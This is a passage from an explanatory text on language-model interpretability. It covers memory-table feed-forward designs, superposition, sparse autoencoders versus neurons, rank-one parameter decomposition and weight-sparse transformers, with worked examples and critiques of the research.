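Engram adds a table to a model. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, instead redesigned the feed-forward layers so that they can become one. Their group at Apple trained transformers in which every feed-forward layer reads the current token's row of the embedding table and nothing else:

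new stream = old stream + attention(old stream) + FF(embedding row)

A layer's output for "Needle" is then the same in every text. After training, developers can compute the outputs for all 128,256 tokens and store them in a table. For the largest model, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, the table holds 128,256 × 24 × 2,048 = 6.3 billion numbers. The feed-forward layers that generate them have about 805 million parameters, so the table saves computation but needs almost eight times as much storage.

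The design also makes the layers easier to study. In an ordinary model, researchers have to run large amounts of text through it to find out what activates a neuron. Here there are only 128,256 possible inputs, so Jaiswal and colleagues could examine all of them. Tokens of the same kind, such as personal names, places or punctuation marks, tended to activate similar neurons.

To find out what the model uses this memory for, the researchers halved the output of every feed-forward layer. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. It fell less on the two tests they count as reasoning tests, from 37.2% to 33.0% on HellaSwag and from 70.2% to 68.0% on PIQA. They conclude that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning.

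Differences in the guessing rate exaggerate part of this contrast but don't fully explain it. The model lost 75% of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy, 35% on HellaSwag and 11% on PIQA. The way the researchers sorted the tests is less convincing. They count LAMBADA as recall, for example, although predicting the last word of a passage depends heavily on reading the passage.

The redesign made predictions worse. After 50 billion tokens of training, a redesigned model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. In the largest models, giving three eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a layer that reads the residual stream nearly closed the gap. Ordinary feed-forward layers evidently do more than store something about each token. A layer that receives only the row for "Needle" can't distinguish the Space Needle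 from a sewing needle, so it can't add facts about the building.

### Word meanings or facts?

In the three-part reading, a table stores word meanings and the feed-forward layers store facts. A phrase table doesn't fit this division. Like the embedding table, it selects rows by tokens alone. But a useful row for "Alexander the Great" would have to identify a particular king, and it is hard to separate the meaning of his name from facts about him.

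The table can even store a fact as a direct answer. If each word is one token, "capital of France is" is a four-token run, so its rows in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could raise the score of "Paris" at "is", where the model predicts the next token. The original Engram models use runs of at most three tokens. Their rows for "capital of France" could add information about Paris at "France", but an attention head would still have to move it to "is".

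If the prompt asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 1998 World Cup, neither table would have a row for the whole question. The model would have to identify France from the context, and its layers would have to supply or retrieve the answer. A small change of wording, such as "France's capital is", also leads to different rows, so a table may need to store the same fact several times. A feed-forward layer can avoid some of this repetition because it reads a vector that earlier layers may have made similar for different wordings.

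## Are table rows, heads and neurons the right units for reading the parameters?

Table rows, attention heads and neurons are useful for a first map of a model's parameters, but they often don't match the mechanisms that training produces. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a single attention behaviour can involve most of the heads in a layer. Some researchers therefore look for better units inside ordinary models, while others train models whose parts are easier to read. Both approaches have worked best in models far smaller than the ones people use.

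### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as "this is French" or "a quotation is open". The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron, or its own dimension of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied what a network does when it has more features than dimensions. The network can store the extra features as overlapping directions, which the paper calls superposition.

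Take three features, A, B and C, and a vector with only two dimensions. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has only feature A, its vector is (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. The dot product is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which becomes 0. So two dimensions can store any one of three features without error.

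Errors arise when two features occur together. A and B add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so both features appear at half strength. Suppose each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. When at least one feature is present, two or more coincide only about one time in twenty. If each is present half the time, they coincide in more than half of those cases. Superposition is therefore a good trade-off for rare features, and most properties of a text are rare.

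Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress made-up features and recover them. A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks that didn't replace negative results with zero never stored more features than they had dimensions.

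### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The residual stream has no special axes, since you could rotate it, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's output. Neurons are different because a feed-forward layer applies its non-linear function to each one separately. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons, but when there are more features than neurons, superposition tends to spread each feature across several of them.

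In one of the toy networks, two neurons shared three features. In simplified form, feature A raises both neurons by 1, B raises the first and lowers the second, and C does the reverse. The layer then replaces negative values with zero:

| Features in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is legal language, B is recipes and C is football. Someone who collected the texts that activate neuron 1 would find contracts and recipes and might conclude that the neuron is meaningless. The next layer can still distinguish all three topics by reading both neurons, unless recipes and football occur together and cancel. Ablation would also mislead, because with neuron 1 switched off, legal language produces (0, 1), the same as football, and the experimenter would see damage to two unrelated abilities.

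These networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real models. They also admit that their working definition of a feature is slightly circular. They define it roughly as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which assumes that such neurons exist. Barez and colleagues add that whether superposition occurs in a neural network depends on what the architecture permits.

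### Do learned features beat neurons?

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need some way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on a model's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

rebuilt x = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training penalises the autoencoder for using many non-zero numbers at once, in the hope that each number will stand for one feature. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 feed-forward neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a published set of autoencoders that learned 425,984 features for this model, 16,384 for each of its 26 layers.

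The equation is almost the same as the one for a plain feed-forward layer, which raises the question of whether the extra network is worth training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two in five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma 2 9B, using a standard set of automatic tests. The scores below are for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The third column is based on only the ten most active neurons at each token, and the last column is for feed-forward layers with random parameters.

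| Test | Autoencoder | Neurons | Top ten neurons | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a short description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a known property, such as sentiment | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Removing one of two entangled properties | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Splitting of one simple concept (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

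In the first test, a language model describes what activates a feature, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. Neurons score within 0.07 of the autoencoder, but random parameters already score 0.679, and the neurons' lead over that baseline is less than a third of the autoencoder's. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 60% of the autoencoder's. The top ten neurons nearly match the autoencoder, but they account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. The third test favours the autoencoder, but the researchers treat its scores as supplementary because they are so unstable.

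Both sets can also be hard to interpret, even if one is "nearly as interpretable" as the other. One of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features, without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The students who examined the Wikipedia model found a pattern for every neuron, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count.

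The two methods can score similarly but find different things. The researchers compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that is trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Only 527 of 9,216 neurons had a close match among the transcoder's 16,384 features (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 41% had nothing even loosely similar. The transcoder may have separated things that individual neurons combine. It may also have learned features that the model doesn't use, since autoencoders can find meaningful-looking features even in a transformer with random parameters.

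*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) concludes that researchers should find out as much as they can by studying neurons before turning to learned features. It concedes that a reasonably complete account of one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cutting the matrices into simpler pieces

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, whereas the three-part reading is about parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them at the company Goodfire, divide up the parameters themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

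W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece has rank one, so it reads a single direction v from its input and writes a single direction u. A neuron's value vector is already such a piece of W_2, with the neuron's own activation as the direction it reads. The new method allows any direction and more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate features in superposition.

You can write a matrix as such a sum in infinitely many ways. To choose one, the group trains the pieces to meet three conditions. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, apart from a small remainder. The model should need as few of them as possible at any position in a text. Weakening or removing the pieces it doesn't need there, in any combination, should not change its output.

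A second network estimates how necessary each piece is to the model at each position, as a number g between 0 and 1. The experimenters then multiply the piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. Some of these multipliers are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to damage the output as much as possible. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates until the damage is small.

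The third demand matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded pieces together would miss their effects. The demand also rules out a trivial solution in which the method creates a separate piece for every training text. The right piece would reproduce the output on its own, but turning on others as well would ruin it.

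The group tested this on a model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They didn't decompose its embedding table, which also serves as the output table, so the results cover only about 28 million parameters and don't show whether table rows are good units. Of 38,912 available pieces, the model used about 10,000 overall and needed an average of 205 at each position. In separate runs, giving the method eight times as many pieces hardly changed how many it used, while transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model and not just the number available.

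### Attention behaviours that span several heads

In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, which by the usual standard makes it a previous-token head, like those that work with induction heads. But Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that span several heads. The model needs these pieces at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

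The same head, like several others, also attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece. So a behaviour can involve many heads, each of which may also take part in other behaviours. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read largely different information from them, which may be why the model uses more than one. A single head can carry only 128 numbers from each position.

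One query piece is less spread out and is mostly in one head, with a smaller share in another. It responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is".

The method may exaggerate how distributed attention is. A query piece has one reading direction but can write to all six heads. The method is designed to use few pieces, so it could cover several heads with one piece even if each head had independently learned to respond to the same direction. It is then partly a matter of convention whether we call the result one mechanism in several heads or several heads doing the same job. Either way, switching off only the best-known head would leave much of the behaviour in place.

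### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found two main routes to this prediction. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first feed-forward layer add information associated with women. The last attention layer then copies this information to "lost". When the researchers removed the attention piece that writes it there, the top prediction changed to "his". The other route starts at "lost", where a feed-forward layer detects a verb and raises the scores of pronouns that might follow it.

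Six pieces are enough for both routes. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, well above the full model's. But they fail the harder test: when the adversarial search can turn other pieces partly on, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six pieces leave out everything that normally suppresses competing answers. A version with 150 pieces withstands the search much better, but the search can still lower the probability to 0.443.

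The difference between 6 and 150 is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that isolates a small part of a model and finds that it still gives the right answer. But the 150 pieces may not all have a meaningful function. The group acknowledges that a strong enough search can exploit faint interference from pieces that are almost inactive, so too strict a test would also reject good explanations.

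For "The prince lost", the researchers again found six sufficient pieces. When they ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default. Some pieces still respond to a mix of texts. One that carries information from "princess" responds to women's names, but also to various other texts, many of them scientific.

### Changing the emoticons by hand

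If a piece has a clear function, an engineer should be able to change that function. The group found several pieces in the third feed-forward layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to other colons. In one of these pieces, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the output table's vector for "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

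ROME, the method used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, also makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix. However, it computes a new input pattern to detect for each fact, whereas this edit reuses a detector that the decomposition had already found. This edit is therefore better evidence about what the original parameters do, at least about which input patterns they detect.

The manual edit was less impressive as a way of editing. The researchers also trained a small add-on to the same matrix in the ordinary way. With 947 examples, the add-on did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects near emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, it did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers call the task cherry-picked because they chose it after seeing that the model had pieces devoted to emoticons.

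### How far the method has got

The most serious limit is that the test model is smaller than GPT-2 small, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the test model. Nobody knows whether larger models divide into pieces as neatly, or whether people could make sense of the far greater number of pieces those models would need.

The decomposition also loses a good deal of the small model's ability when only the pieces that the method marks as needed are on. It then predicts text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training, though with all the pieces on it does almost as well as the original. The adversarial search is weak too. The damage to the output is moderate after 20 steps of searching (0.83 on a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ), but it reaches 40.2 after 320 steps. The method therefore only partly achieves its aim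 of making unneeded pieces removable in any combination.

The behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in detail concern grammar, punctuation and brackets. None tests factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is", so the paper can't show whether a model stores a fact as one piece, a few or hundreds.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, it is harder to spread a feature over many neurons, so there is less opportunity for superposition during training.

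For 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance. What remained had about one sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
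2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, and its output favours the matching closing mark.

Neurons and heads work well as units here, and the query-key and value-output parts of the head have separate, readable functions. But the researchers chose this circuit partly because it looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

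A second task gives some reason to think that ordinary models work similarly. To decide whether a list is inside another list, a sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that these models will probably never match the best ones. The researchers have had difficulty getting beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the models readable.

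Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested parameters individually. They set one non-zero feed-forward parameter to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. To pass, the rule had to account for at least three quarters of the parameter's effect on new text. One parameter in a sparse model, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the parameters passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Part of this gap may be because a single parameter in an ordinary model usually has too small an effect to measure well. Still, the low figures fit the view that a number such as 0.01093 in an ordinary model has no meaning of its own.

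*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) tries to make units readable without forcing parameters to zero. It squeezes each number in an attention head's value vector into the range from 0 to 1 and trains it to be active rarely and decisively. Depending on the design, 44% to 62% of these numbers became selective detectors, and a model with 125 million parameters did about as well as an ordinary one. The comparison used one training run per design at one size, so it is only early evidence that units can be made readable without much loss of performance.

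### A first map or the wrong boundaries?

There are practical reasons to start with the architectural parts. Everyone can agree where a head begins and ends, and nobody has to train a second network, which might introduce structure that the model doesn't have. The parts also differ in what they can do. In the princess example, a feed-forward layer adds information about the word, and attention carries it to the position where it is used. Researchers had already inferred this division of labour from whole layers.

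The case against these units is strongest for individual heads and neurons. The previous-token behaviour persists outside the head it is attributed to, and the ability to name capitals seems to depend on many heads. Calling a unit "the capital head" or "the Paris neuron" implies that it contains the whole mechanism, which is usually the part of the claim with the least evidence.

The decomposition doesn't provide the same evidence against the larger boundary between attention and feed-forward layers. It splits one matrix at a time, so each piece belongs to a single matrix. Pieces from different layers clearly work together, but the group rarely used its procedure for joining pieces into larger units. The group could therefore find mechanisms that cross heads much more easily than single mechanisms that cross layers.

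Researchers could compare the two kinds of unit fairly by testing them on facts. They could decompose the parameters of a model that can name many capitals, remove the pieces that matter most for naming France's capital, and compare the result with removing the heads or neurons that matter most for it. If the pieces are the better units, removing them should stop the model from answering "Paris" however the question is worded, while it still names Cairo as Egypt's capital, writes grammatically and answers other questions about France. Removing enough heads or neurons to have the same effect on "Paris" should then do more damage to the model's other abilities.
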